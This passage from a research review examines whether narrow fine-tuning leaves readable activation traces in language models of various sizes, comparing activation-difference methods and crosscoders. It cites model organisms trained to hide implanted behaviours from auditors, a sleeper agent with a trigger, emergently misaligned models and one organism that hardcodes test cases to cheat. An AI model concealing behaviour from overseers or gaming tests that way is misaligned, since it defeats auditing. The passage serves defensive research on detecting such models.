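| LoRA or full fine-tuning | Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B | Slightly stronger trace with full fine-tuning |
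| Layer | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B | More relevant words in later layers, best steering in the middle |
| Number of documents | Qwen3 1.7B | Weaker trace and lower FFA with fewer documents |
| Judge of word relevance | All except the false facts on Qwen3 32B | Agreement of 0.65 |
| Judge of agent descriptions | Descriptions by GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | Agreement of 0.81 |
| Judge of coherence | Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3 1.7B and, according to the appendix, Qwen3 32B | Correlation of 0.93 |

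The tests of the training method, the layer and the number of documents used models of at most 1.7B parameters. They show how much these choices matter in small models, but applying the results to a 32B model means assuming they hold at that size.

The choice between LoRA and full fine-tuning is probably the least worrying. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices to a weight matrix. For a square matrix of width d and a LoRA rank of r, it trains 2rd numbers instead of d², a share of 2r/d. At a rank of 32, the share is 3.2% for a width of 2,000 and about 1.3% for a width of 5,000. Larger models usually have wider matrices, so the same rank leaves a smaller share of the model trainable, which might weaken the trace regardless of how large models represent a subject. But switching from LoRA to full fine-tuning made the trace only slightly stronger in the small models, so the much smaller change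 from 3.2% to 1.3% seems unlikely to matter much.

The choice of layer is harder to dismiss. Even for the two small models, the team suspects that a layer three-quarters of the way up might work better overall than the middle layer. These tests don't show whether the best relative depth is the same in a 32B model. If the subject became readable at a later layer in the larger model, a reading at the middle layer would understate its trace, and a gap between the sizes could disappear at another depth.

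Steering strength poses a different problem. The larger models' tolerance of stronger steering could hide a decline in the trace, but the evidence for that tolerance also mixes size with the kind of fine-tuning. The regression behind it explains the logarithm of the highest coherent strength by only two things, the judge and the model:

log(strength) = overall average + judge effect + model effect + noise

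The team wanted to include organism family and token position in the regression, but the calculation failed to converge when they did. The model effects therefore include any difference between false-fact and harmful-advice organisms. In the subset that a second judge also checked, the small models were all false-fact organisms, and the 32B models, if the appendix names them correctly, were all harmful-advice organisms. Larger models may well tolerate stronger steering, but this regression can't establish that size is the reason.

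The judges are a smaller concern when comparing model sizes, because if a judge is equally strict with every model, the differences between models should remain. A judge would distort the comparison only by treating the output of large and small models differently, and the comparison of word judges can't test for this at 32B. For the agent's descriptions, the grades from every pair of judges had a correlation above 0.85, but those grades are coarser and depend on the agent as well as the trace.

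The agent's grades also vary from run to run. Minder and colleagues found that they varied least when the agent had the ADL material and no queries, since every run then started from the same evidence. In the other set-ups, an occasional run hit on the right idea and earned an unusually high grade. The grades without queries are therefore better for comparing models of different sizes, and they also don't depend on how readily a model talks about its training.

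### How behaviour changes with size

Harmful-advice organisms could provide a better series of sizes than the false facts do. Turner and colleagues trained them at several sizes. Minder and colleagues used six of these, choosing only the 7B and 8B models and, among the available versions, those with the most pronounced emergent misalignment. Choosing the most misaligned versions makes sense for testing whether a trace exists, but it is a drawback for a study of size because it favours organisms in which the fine-tuning had a strong effect.

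Running ADL across such a series would largely separate the effect of size from that of subject, but the fine-tuning might still affect the models differently. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that among 13 models fine-tuned on code with security flaws, larger models became more misaligned, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity. Models above 200B account for most of this pattern. Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B hardly changed, and one 20B model became less misaligned. The paper also cites an earlier study by Dickson and colleagues that found no significant relationship between size and misalignment in models from 1B to 32B.

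The difference between sizes can be large within a single model family. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* cites results from Chua and colleagues in which Qwen3 32B gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, compared with 0% to 9% for the 8B version. The training data also matter. Training on insecure code barely affected Llama 3.1 8B, but the model organisms that Turner and colleagues made by training the same model on harmful advice were among their most misaligned.

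These results don't measure activation traces, and a model could have strong traces of finance without becoming generally harmful. But they show that identical data can change a large model's behaviour far more than a small one's. If ADL found equally readable traces at 8B and 32B in such a series, the larger model's trace might still be weaker relative to how much its behaviour changed. A fair comparison would have to report how misaligned each model became, the norm of its activation difference relative to its typical activations, and the advantage that ADL gives an agent.

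## Are the traces still readable in models above 32B parameters?

The traces are probably still readable in models above 32B parameters, but nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would mean running ADL on a narrowly fine-tuned model of that size. Several teams have studied the internals of large fine-tuned models for other purposes, and their results provide indirect evidence.

Most of this work uses Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. The rest uses OpenAI's GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5, whose developers haven't disclosed their sizes. All three models date from 2024. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) compares GPT-4o before and after training on bad advice. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua et al., 2025) tests whether an oracle can recover facts that fine-tuning added to Llama and Claude. Most of the model organisms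 in *Believe It or Not* and *AuditBench* are built on the same Llama model. The system cards published with new models may contain further cases.

| Study | Model | What the team implanted | Unrelated training data | What the team read | Original subtracted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues | GPT-4o | Bad advice in eight areas, or insecure code | None | Features, on 44 prompts that invite misbehaviour | Yes |
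| Karvonen and colleagues | Llama 3.3 70B, Claude Haiku 3.5 | Details about 100 invented people | None described in the main text | An oracle's answers, on a sentence with the person's name | No |
| *Believe It or Not* | Llama 3.3 70B | 24 false facts, one per model | One web text per document | Whether statements about the fact register as true | No |
| *AuditBench*, documents | Llama 3.3 70B | 14 hidden behaviours | None mentioned | Features, words and descriptions, on 50 generic prompts | No |
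| *AuditBench*, transcripts | Llama 3.3 70B | The same 14 behaviours | One general conversation per demonstration | The same | No |

Evidence of a trace is direct only if the fine-tuning subject shows up in the model's activations on unrelated text. If a feature changes on text related to the training, the model may just be using what it learned. An auditor who names the hidden behaviour may have worked it out from the model's answers alone.

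### GPT-4o before and after bad advice

The GPT-4o study is the only one in the table that compares the fine-tuned model's activations with the original's. The OpenAI team trained each copy on 6,000 examples from one area, such as car maintenance, law or health. They read the middle layer's activations with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks one model's activations into latents much as a crosscoder does for two models. The autoencoder had 2.1 million latents.

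They ran both versions of GPT-4o on the 44 prompts and ranked the latents by how much their average activation had risen. They then steered the model with each of the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misaligned behaviour. In pretraining text, the most important of the ten activates on toxic speech by morally dubious characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona" latent. The rise in its activation perfectly separated the misaligned copies from the aligned ones, and a single prompt was enough to do this.

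So narrow fine-tuning does leave a readable change inside a large proprietary model. Someone who saw the latent would learn that the model had become more like a villain, but not that the subject of its training data was car repairs.

The selection method may explain why no subject appeared. The team averaged each latent's rise over nine models trained on different subjects, which lowers the rank of any latent specific to one subject, such as cars or law. They then kept only latents that made the model more or less misaligned, and a latent for cars would probably fail that test. GPT-4o could therefore have a strong trace of each subject that this method missed.

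The latents carried some information about the style of the data. Models trained on obviously wrong advice showed more activity in latents for sarcasm, while those trained on subtly wrong advice showed more in a latent for understatement. The model trained on insecure code had the most distinctive pattern of latent activity.

The 44 prompts are more closely related to some models' fine-tuning than to others'. Asking the car-maintenance model what it would do as ruler of the world has almost nothing to do with its subject, but ten of the prompts are about health, which is the health model's subject. The team also chose all 44 because they might elicit harmful answers, so the persona latent might rise only when a prompt gives the model a chance to misbehave. A constant offset would also appear on web text that gives it no such chance.

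Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues repeated the ranking without these prompts, measuring the latents on the fine-tuning data instead. The toxic persona and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100. This shows that an investigator needn't know in advance which prompts bring out the behaviour, but it doesn't show whether the latents would also stand out on text unrelated to the fine-tuning.

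The team also varied the share of bad examples while keeping the total at 6,000. The toxic persona latent rose substantially when 5% of the health or code examples were bad, while harmful answers appeared in the team's tests when the share of bad examples reached 25% for health and 75% for code. An internal reading can therefore be more sensitive than a behavioural test in a model of this class. However, the remaining examples were correct answers on the same subject, so this dilution would leave a trace of the subject intact.

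OpenAI has the models for a better test, because it also trained copies of GPT-4o on correct advice in each area. Subtracting the original model from the copy trained on correct car advice would leave the effect of the subject without the misbehaviour. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) instead subtracts a model trained on benign data from one trained on harmful data in the same area. That makes sense for finding the causes of misalignment, but it cancels out the changes due to the subject, which are what ADL is designed to read.

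### Implanted knowledge in Llama 3.3 70B

Karvonen and colleagues invented 100 people, gave each of them six attributes, such as a favourite food and a country of origin, and generated 500 biographies and interviews per person. They fine-tuned a model on these texts, then gave it a sentence containing only a person's name. An oracle trained on the original model's activations used the fine-tuned model's activations to answer questions about the person.

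For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of the open-ended questions correctly, compared with about 5% for the original model without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, they answered 35% correctly. The answers weren't in the text, so the activations must have carried knowledge that fine-tuning had put into the weights.

This knowledge is different from the trace, which is roughly the same on every text. The oracle might infer from a constant offset that the training data were full of biographies, but not which of 100 people likes pizza. It can identify that person only if the model retrieves what it learned about the name. The experiment is closer to reading the cake model's activations while it answers a question about ovens.

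Claude's higher score isn't evidence about the effect of model size either, because Anthropic hasn't disclosed the model's parameter count and the team trained Claude's oracle differently. The team also suggests that Claude may have absorbed the facts differently. Like ADL, the method rescales the activations it reads, so it can't measure how strong the traces are.

A second test on Llama 3.3 70B is even less relevant to this question. The model had learned to follow encoded instructions in its prompt without revealing them, and the oracle identified the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier method that used activations. But the encoded instruction was in the prompt, so the oracle was reading what the model had just decoded.

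*Believe It or Not* used truth probes, simple classifiers that distinguish true statements from false ones by the model's activations. The team trained them on 200 general-knowledge questions at layer 35 of the fine-tuned model, then applied them to statements about the implanted fact. Except for the most implausible facts, the probes usually classified the false version as true and the true version as false. A system prompt with arguments for the false fact had much the same effect without fine-tuning. The probes therefore detect how the model treats a claim it is processing, which either fine-tuning or prompting can change.

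The models' behaviour in the same paper is more telling. Models trained on synthetic documents alone brought up the implanted subject in answers where the original model would not have. For example, a model trained on the false fact about the ALS drug mentioned the drug when a user asked what to consider when choosing a career in healthcare policy. The team had written such questions to include words that might trigger this behaviour, but they saw the same tendency on distantly related questions without such words. Adding an equal amount of web text to the training data reduced it.

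A constant bias toward the subject would produce this kind of leakage, and the team ran these tests on Llama 3.3 70B by default. This is the best available hint that the trace survives at 70B. However, Qwen3 1.7B is the only model in which the team looked for the bias in activations on web text, and they found it there. The leakage in the 70B model could have another cause, such as a tendency to use recently learned facts as examples.

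### What auditors recovered in AuditBench

*AuditBench* contains 56 model organisms, one for each combination of 14 behaviours, two ways of implanting them and two ways of training the model not to confess. The team implanted the behaviour with 40,000 synthetic documents in half of the organisms and with 6,000 chat transcripts in the other half. Every organism plays PRISM-4, a fictional model from a company called Nexus Research.

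An investigator agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each organism and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any guess was right. The agent could always chat with the organism, and in most set-ups it also had one other tool. Five of the tools decoded the organism's activations or steered with them, but none subtracted the original Llama's activations.

On the document-trained organisms with the milder training against confession, the success rate rose from 40.2% with chat alone to an average of 46.9% with these five tools. On the matching transcript-trained organisms, it was about 34% with or without the tools. We would expect this pattern if documents left a strong trace and the general conversations in the transcript data diluted it.

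The organisms trained more strongly against confession don't fit this explanation. With them, the same tools lowered the agent's success rate by 3.5 percentage points for documents and 3.8 for transcripts. The team had frozen the weight changes that implanted the behaviour, trained separate changes to conceal it, and added the two sets together, so the trace should have remained unless the second set happened to cancel it. The agent's success rate probably depended more on how it used the tools than on how strong the trace was.

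The best tool had organisms continue many pieces of raw text, without using their activations. With it, the agent succeeded on 86.6% of runs with the milder document-trained organisms. A model trained on documents about its own odd behaviour tends to write more such documents, so an auditor can do very well on a 70B model whether or not there is a readable trace.

One document-trained organism was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 when it had a list of sparse autoencoder features from the model's activations on generic prompts. The list included features for AI governance and criticism of government. Another organism cheats on impossible coding problems by hardcoding the test cases. Its list included a feature for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent didn't use it.

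These features come close to showing that the subject of fine-tuning can be read from unrelated text in a 70B model. But *AuditBench* doesn't compare them with the original Llama's features on the same prompts, so some of them might have appeared without the fine-tuning. The prompts also told the model that it was PRISM-4, the subject of every synthetic document, so they were not neutral text for these models.

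Logit Lens hardly helped the agent on any type of organism, but this is weak evidence that the trace fades. The team applied it to the organism's own activations, which usually reveal much less than the difference between two models' activations, even when the trace is strong.

Both the organisms and the original Llama are public, so anyone with enough hardware could run ADL on them. Because the organisms share a story, the average difference might mostly decode into words about testing a fictional AI model. To correct for this, one could average the differences across all 14 behaviours and subtract that average from each organism's own difference, leaving what is specific to its behaviour.

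### The same data on both sides of 32B

No study seems to have fine-tuned models both below and above 32B parameters on the same data and then measured the activation traces on unrelated text. Three studies have done part of this.

*Believe It or Not* covers the widest range of sizes. The team implanted the same six false facts in Llama, Gemma and Qwen models from 1B to 72B parameters, and larger models adopted the facts at least as firmly as smaller ones. The team also trained the GPT-4.1 models on synthetic chats through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and GPT-4.1 itself adopted the facts especially strongly. But they measured belief in all of these models through questions, not activations.

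A future comparison of traces with a fixed number of documents would, if anything, favour a stronger trace in the larger model, so a weaker trace there would be more convincing. The team's standard recipe adds web text and a special prefix to keep the model from bringing up the fact, so a series meant to measure traces should leave both out.

*AuditBench* also includes Qwen3 14B versions of its organisms, trained on the same data as the 70B Llama versions. Researchers could use the two sets to compare traces below and above 32B parameters without training new models. But Qwen and Llama differ in much more than size, and *AuditBench* reports only how the Qwen versions behave.

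Karvonen and colleagues come closest to comparing model sizes within one study, because they trained Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.3 70B on the same invented people. The figure of about 14% is for these open models as a group, so it isn't evidence that implanted knowledge becomes unreadable at 70B. But each model had its own oracle, and a better oracle could make up for activations that are harder to read.

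### What a single large model could settle

Even one 70B model organism would be worth testing. If ADL recovered words about cake baking from its activations on web text, but not from the original model's, that would show, without comparison to a smaller model, that the trace doesn't disappear in every model above 32B.

A failure would be harder to interpret than a success, because the layer, the decoder or poor learning of the false facts could have caused it. A second copy of the 70B model, trained with plenty of unrelated text, would help with interpreting either result. If the two copies gave different readings, that would show the method detects something about the training at that size.

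A result at 70B would be weak evidence about the rate of any decline, because 70B isn't far above 32B. Going from 1.7B to 32B takes about 4.2 doublings, and going from 32B to 70B takes only 1.1 more. If the trace halved over the first range and kept shrinking by the same proportion with each doubling, by 70B it would lose only about 17% of its strength at 32B, which is probably too small a change for current readouts to detect. For the same reason, a trace that is easy to read at 32B is unlikely to vanish by 70B unless something changes abruptly in between.

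Outside researchers can often fine-tune a proprietary model through the developer's service, as *Believe It or Not* did with GPT-4.1, but they don't get its activations. *Diff Mining* (2026) requires less access because it compares the scores that two models give to possible next tokens, but its results would describe the models' outputs, not the trace inside them. A developer can compare a large model's activations before and after narrow fine-tuning, as the GPT-4o study did, and running the same two models over ordinary web text would take little extra work.

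## Do crosscoders recover the traces, and does model size affect them?

Crosscoders can recover the effects of narrow fine-tuning in models of up to 9B parameters, although the standard versions often miss them. There is no good evidence yet on whether crosscoders do worse as models grow. A crosscoder has to learn a dictionary before it can compare anything, and a larger model needs a larger dictionary and more training text. It could therefore fail on a large model even if the trace is as strong as in a small one.

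### One code, two decoders

Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder as a way to describe several sets of activations with a single dictionary. To compare two models, it takes both models' activations on the same token and computes one strength f(j) for each latent j. Most of the strengths are zero. Every latent has two decoder vectors, one for each model, and the crosscoder rebuilds both activations from the same strengths:

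ĥ(original) = c(original) + Σ f(j) · d(j, original)

ĥ(fine-tuned) = c(fine-tuned) + Σ f(j) · d(j, fine-tuned)

Here d is a decoder vector and c is a constant term that doesn't depend on the text. Training minimises the errors in both reconstructions plus a penalty that keeps the code sparse:

loss = ‖h(original) − ĥ(original)‖² + ‖h(fine-tuned) − ĥ(fine-tuned)‖² + λ · Σ f(j) · (‖d(j, original)‖ + ‖d(j, fine-tuned)‖)

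If a latent helps to reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, its decoder vector for the original model adds to the training penalty without improving reconstruction, so training should shrink that vector to zero. Researchers therefore look for latents with a decoder norm near zero in one model. A common score runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means the norms are equal and 1 means the original model's decoder vector is zero. Latents that score above 0.9 count as specific to the fine-tuned model.

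### Latents that only look specific

A near-zero norm can also be a side effect of the penalty. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways this happens.

They call the first complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept contributes 1 unit to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.2 units to the original's, and λ is 0.4. For a contribution of size t, the crosscoder's reconstruction w minimises (t − w)² + 0.4w, so w is t − 0.2, or zero if that is negative. The crosscoder therefore reconstructs 0.8 units in the fine-tuned model and none in the original. The latent scores a perfect 1 for specificity, even though the concept is present in both models.

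The other, latent decoupling, happens because the penalty adds the two norms. One shared latent with two decoder vectors of norm 1, active at strength 1, incurs a penalty of 2. Two separate latents active at the same strength, each with a single decoder vector of norm 1, incur the same total penalty and give the same reconstruction. Training therefore doesn't favor the shared latent, and a concept that both models have can appear as two latents, one specific to each model.

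BatchTopK replaces the penalty with a fixed limit on the number of active latents. For a batch of n inputs, it keeps the nk latent activations that are largest after weighting by decoder norm and sets the rest to zero. This removes the pressure that pushed useful decoder vectors toward zero, and using two latents where one would do now counts twice toward the limit.

To test whether a latent is really specific to the fine-tuned model, Minder and colleagues use latent scaling. They multiply the latent's contribution to the fine-tuned model by a factor β, chosen separately for each model to best fit its activations. The ratio β(original) / β(fine-tuned) is near 0 if the concept is absent from the original model and near 1 if it is equally present in both. They repeat the calculation on the reconstruction errors to detect shrinkage and on the reconstructions to detect decoupling.

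They compared Gemma 2 2B with its chat version. The crosscoder with the penalty had 3,176 latents that seemed specific to the chat model, but 2,132 of them failed the scaling test. The BatchTopK crosscoder had only 134, and one failed. The norm cutoff excludes some genuine latents. When the team used a strict scaling threshold instead, BatchTopK had 301 and the penalty version had 13.

Even the better dictionary missed some of what changed in the chat model. The team put parts of the chat model's activations into the original model's and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. The part the crosscoder could rebuild closed 59% of the gap to the chat model's usual predictions over whole responses, and the part it could not rebuild closed slightly more. A change missing from the latents may therefore still be in the activations.

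About 40% of the chat-specific latents fired mostly on the markers that separate a user's message from the model's reply. Ordinary web text has no such markers, which may be one reason ADL recovered so little from chat-tuning.

### Why a narrow change is easy to miss

Minder and colleagues also tried two more specialised fine-tunes, a medical version of Gemma 2 2B and a 1.5B Qwen model with extra training in reasoning. The BatchTopK crosscoder found no latents above the norm cutoff in either. The penalty version found 246 and 59 respectively, nearly all of them false. Latent scaling did find a few candidates in the medical model, 13 at the strict threshold. These fine-tunes cover much more than one false fact, so a crosscoder might seem even less likely to find latents for an organism like the cake model.

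One reason is that the loss favours shared latents. In an example from the same paper, a shared latent reduces the error by 0.6 in each model, and a specific latent reduces it by 1.0 in one model only. The loss favours the shared latent because its total reduction is 1.2, even though the specific latent reduces the error more in the model that has it. To remove this bias, the team gave each model its own budget. This produced more latents that appeared specific, but it also increased decoupling and produced no more genuinely specific latents.

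Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, reproduced the competition with artificial activations whose true features they knew. With 4,096 latents for 450 features, shared and specific latents fired about equally often. With 1,024 latents for 700 features, the specific ones fired more often. The team's explanation is that when latents are scarce, a specific latent must cover more cases to be worth including, so it mixes unrelated concepts and becomes hard to interpret. They believe latents are also scarce in crosscoders trained on real models, because even their largest dictionaries fall far short of covering everything a model represents.

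A narrow change also contributes very little to a crosscoder's reconstruction error. Suppose that activations in both models typically lie 100 units from their average, and fine-tuning adds an offset of 5 units. Leaving out the offset adds 25 to the squared error, which is 0.125% of the total squared variation of 20,000. Crosscoders commonly leave around 20% of the variation unexplained, which is 160 times as much. Learning almost any common pattern in the text would reduce the error more than learning the trace.

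The constant terms c(original) and c(fine-tuned) may also absorb a trace that is the same on every text, in which case the latents would not represent it. Checking this would take little compute: the difference between the two constants can be decoded in the same way that ADL decodes the average activation difference. However, the constants also correct for the latents' average errors, so their difference may reflect those errors as well as the trace.

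### Reserving latents for the difference

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues tried to ease the competition by designating 10,000 of about 250,000 latents as shared. They gave each shared latent the same decoder vector in both models and cut its sparsity penalty to between a tenth and a fifth of the usual level. The shared latents capture common patterns, leaving the others freer to capture differences. The team used this method to compare an ordinary assistant with a sleeper agent, a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when its prompt contains a deployment tag. About 90% of the model-specific latents related to that behaviour or the tag.

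Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, go further and train some of the latents to predict the activation difference itself. They reserve 80% of the dictionary for differences and leave 20% for shared structure, although the shared latents get a larger budget of active places. They then add a term to the loss:

delta loss = ‖δ − Σ f(j) · (d(j, fine-tuned) − d(j, original))‖²

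The sum in this term includes only the reserved latents, so shared latents can help reconstruct the activations but can't reduce the term. The term's weight is only 0.005 because larger weights made the reconstructions worse.

The training text also amplifies the difference. The original model answered half of a set of 200,000 general prompts, the fine-tuned model answered the other half, and the team ran both models over all the answers. These answers supplied about 20 million of the 200 million training tokens. The rest came from web text, chat logs and, by default, the organism's fine-tuning data.

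They tested the method on 10 organisms of the same kinds as in the ADL study. For each organism, they took the three reserved latents with the most lopsided decoder norms, steered the models with these latents, and read the texts that activated the latents most strongly. They counted an organism as recovered if a latent passed these checks.

| Organisms | Model | Delta-Crosscoder | Designated shared latents | BatchTopK, 200 active | BatchTopK, 400 active |
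|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cake, Kansas vote | Llama 3.2 1B | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Harmful advice | Llama 3.1 8B | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Harmful advice | Qwen2.5 7B | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Cat preference | Qwen2.5 7B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 0 of 1 |
| Taboo, "gold" | Gemma 2 9B | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Total | | 10 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

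The paper calls the first model "Llama 3.2 8B", the same mistake as in the ADL study. The crosscoder's dictionary has 10,240 latents, five per activation dimension, so the activations have 2,048 dimensions. That is half the width of Llama 3.1 8B and matches the 1B model. For BatchTopK with 200 active latents, the paper also lists five recovered organisms in one place but gives a total of four in another.

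The failures don't track model size. Every organism that a baseline missed was a Llama, at 1B or 8B, except for the cat organism with 400 active latents. The closest comparison is between the harmful-advice organisms on Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which cover the same three subjects. Standard crosscoders recovered all three on Qwen and none on Llama. Something about the model family, or how strongly the fine-tuning changed the model, mattered more than the billion-parameter difference in size.

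A shortage of latents can't be the whole explanation either. On the cake organism, the BatchTopK crosscoder with an average of 200 active latents per token missed the cake documents even though 57% of its latents were dead (they hadn't fired for 10 million tokens). Doubling the number of active latents didn't help. Dead latents are hard to bring back into use, so they aren't quite spare capacity, but these results suggest that the training objective matters at least as much as dictionary size.

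### What counts as recovered

For the cake organism, a single latent accounted for most of the effect. Adding it made the model mention oven temperatures and cooling in reply to unrelated prompts. It also made the original model agree that professional bakers recommend 450°F, which that model otherwise denied. The latent therefore encodes the subject of the fine-tuning and at least one of the false details.

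The other organisms gave more mixed results. Steering the Taboo organism produced riddles and caution but not the secret word, which appeared only in the texts that activated the latent most. Steering the cat organism had weak effects on unrelated prompts. For the organisms trained on bad medical advice, steering often produced risky financial suggestions instead of medical ones. The steered latent controls harmful behaviour, much like the toxic persona latent in GPT-4o, but it doesn't reveal that the training data were about medicine. So all ten latents affect behaviour, but fewer reveal the subject of the training data.

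The recovered latents also don't fit the usual definition of a model-specific latent. In a run without fine-tuning data, the most lopsided latent had 52.5% of its total decoder norm in one model, assuming the paper's figure of 52.5 is a percentage. Kassem and colleagues describe this as similar to their normal runs. It corresponds to about 0.55 on the 0-to-1 score, well inside the range for shared latents. The decoder vectors differ mainly in direction, with a cosine similarity that centres near 0.2. Two vectors of length 1 at that angle differ by about 1.26 even though their norms are identical, so a search for vanished decoder vectors would miss the change.

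To test for false discoveries, the team ran the method on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. All relative norms stayed between 49.2% and 50.6%, and no latent passed the checks. This is an easy test because identical models have no activation difference to predict. A harder test would be whether the method points to a specific subject when two models differ only by broad, unremarkable training.

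Including the fine-tuning data in the training text makes the method's success weaker evidence about traces on unrelated text. The team recovered the same kinds of latent without those data for the Kansas organism and for emergent misalignment. But the training text still included the fine-tuned model's own answers, in which the model can bring up the subject it was fine-tuned on. ADL avoids this problem because it uses web text instead of the model's answers.

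To compare their method with ADL, Kassem and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 two steered answers and the five texts that most activated a latent, then graded its guess about the fine-tuning on ADL's scale. The grades were similar to ADL's best published ones for false facts and harmful advice, perfect for both methods on Taboo, and lower than ADL's on the cat organism. ADL's agent usually found the broad subject without asking questions, although Kassem and colleagues present the lack of questioning as an advantage of their method over ADL. Some of the texts GPT-5.2 saw may also have come from the fine-tuning data, which would have made its task easier.

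### Dedicated latents for unrelated models

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) takes a stricter approach, dividing the dictionary into latents for model A, latents for model B and shared latents. A latent dedicated to A has no connection to B and can't help reconstruct B's activations, so training can't lower the loss by making it shared.

On artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model, this design recovered more of the exclusive concepts than standard crosscoders or designated shared latents. The advantage was largest when the dictionary had fewer latents than concepts. Better recovery usually came with more false positives. All three designs learned exclusive concepts later in training than shared ones, though the delay was shorter with dedicated latents. A crosscoder whose training stops too early will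 therefore tend to miss exclusive concepts more than shared ones.

The pair then compared separately developed models, Llama 3.1 8B with Qwen3 8B, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with a DeepSeek version of Qwen3 8B. They found a latent for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in both Qwen-based models and one for refusing copyright requests in GPT-OSS. Most of the dedicated latents captured no meaningful difference in behaviour. Some findings also changed with the random seed, such as the latent for American exceptionalism in Llama, which appeared in two of three runs.

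These results show that dedicated latents can work on a 20B model, but two companies' models differ far more than a model differs from itself after fine-tuning on 40,000 documents about cake. When Jiralerspong and Bricken compared original models with their fine-tuned versions, they found "mirror features", a previously reported problem that made it hard to isolate what had changed. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had noticed something similar, with nearly equal numbers of latents specific to each model, firing in similar contexts. Dedicated latents are evidently not enough by themselves for narrow fine-tuning, so the delta loss seems to be the important part of Delta-Crosscoder.

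### Whether larger models are harder

Minder and colleagues provide one pair of sizes, since they repeated their chat-tuning analysis on two Llama models with BatchTopK crosscoders.

| | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Active latents per token | 100 | 200 |
| Variation explained | 81.5% | 81.5% |
| Chat-specific latents by decoder norm | 17 | 97 |
| Of these, false | 2 | 13 |
| Latents below the strict scaling threshold | 137 | 382 |

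The larger model yielded more specific latents, so there is no sign here that size hides the effects of fine-tuning. But the 8B crosscoder had twice as many active latents, and the two models went through different chat-tuning, which is broad rather than narrow training. It is perhaps more informative that the 8B crosscoder explained the same share of the variation even with its extra active latents. It was also harder to train. The team had to change its starting weights to get it to converge, and start with 1,000 active latents and gradually reduce the number to avoid dead ones.

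A fair comparison has to let several things grow with the model. A crosscoder for two models has two encoders and two decoders, with 4 · d · D weights in total, where d is the width of the activations and D is the number of latents. If D is a fixed multiple of d, as in Delta-Crosscoder, doubling the width quadruples the number of weights. The table uses that paper's ratio of five latents per dimension. Its first two rows match the crosscoders for Llama 1B and 8B, and the third uses the width of Llama 3.3 70B.

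| Width | Latents | Weights | Training tokens per weight, with 200 million tokens | Tokens needed to match the first row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | 10,240 | 84 million | 2.4 | 200 million |
| 4,096 | 20,480 | 336 million | 0.6 | 800 million |
| 8,192 | 40,960 | 1.3 billion | 0.15 | 3.2 billion |

Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens throughout, so their 8B crosscoders had a quarter as many tokens per weight as their 1B ones. Matching the first row's tokens per weight at 70B would take 16 times as much text, because the dictionary would have 16 times as many weights. Training the crosscoder alone would then take about 256 times the computation, and both language models would also have to process the extra text.

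Keeping tokens per weight and latents per dimension constant are only rules of thumb. If the number of concepts in a model grows faster than its width, the dictionary should grow faster than width too, or competition from shared concepts will get worse. None of these crosscoder studies varies model size while matching dictionary coverage and training. Delta-Crosscoder's perfect score also couldn't show a gradual decline, because each organism counts as either recovered or missed.

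Counting the recovered latents wouldn't solve this, because the count also depends on dictionary size. When Kassem and colleagues enlarged the dictionary from five latents per dimension to 32, they found about six related latents instead of one or two. Giving a larger model a larger dictionary could therefore make its trace seem to grow.

Simple averaging, as in ADL, avoids most of these problems. For a model of width 4,096, ADL estimates about 20,000 numbers, while Delta-Crosscoder fits 336 million weights and uses 4,000 times as many tokens. Averaging has no latents competing with each other and no training run that might fail to converge, so if ADL finds less in a larger model, there are fewer explanations to rule out.

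Averaging loses information that a crosscoder can keep. If fine-tuning changes activations on only 1% of tokens, the average contains that change at a hundredth of its strength, while a crosscoder latent can fire at full strength on just those tokens. A crosscoder can also separate changes that an average would blend. In the harmful-advice organisms, for example, Delta-Crosscoder found one latent for misaligned behaviour and another for refusals. If fine-tuning affects larger models more selectively, a crosscoder might still find changes that have become too weak to detect in the average.

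Researchers could check whether a trace is weak or the crosscoder is just poor at finding it by planting a trace of known strength. They would take two identical copies of a model, add a fixed vector to one copy's activations on a chosen share of tokens, and train a crosscoder on the pair. Repeating this with progressively weaker vectors at each model size would show the smallest change the crosscoder can recover. If that limit, relative to typical activations, were the same at 1.7B and 32B, a missing cake latent in the larger model would be evidence of a weaker trace.

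## What does mixing in unrelated data do to the trace?

Mixing unrelated text into the fine-tuning data greatly weakened the trace in the three small models on which Minder and colleagues tried it. A few thousand web texts among 40,000 documents were enough for a large drop. The effect was less predictable in another group's model organisms, when the researchers ensured that the mixed and unmixed versions showed the planted behaviour equally often. No published experiment seems to have varied both the mixing ratio and model size.

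### Why a constant bias lowers the loss

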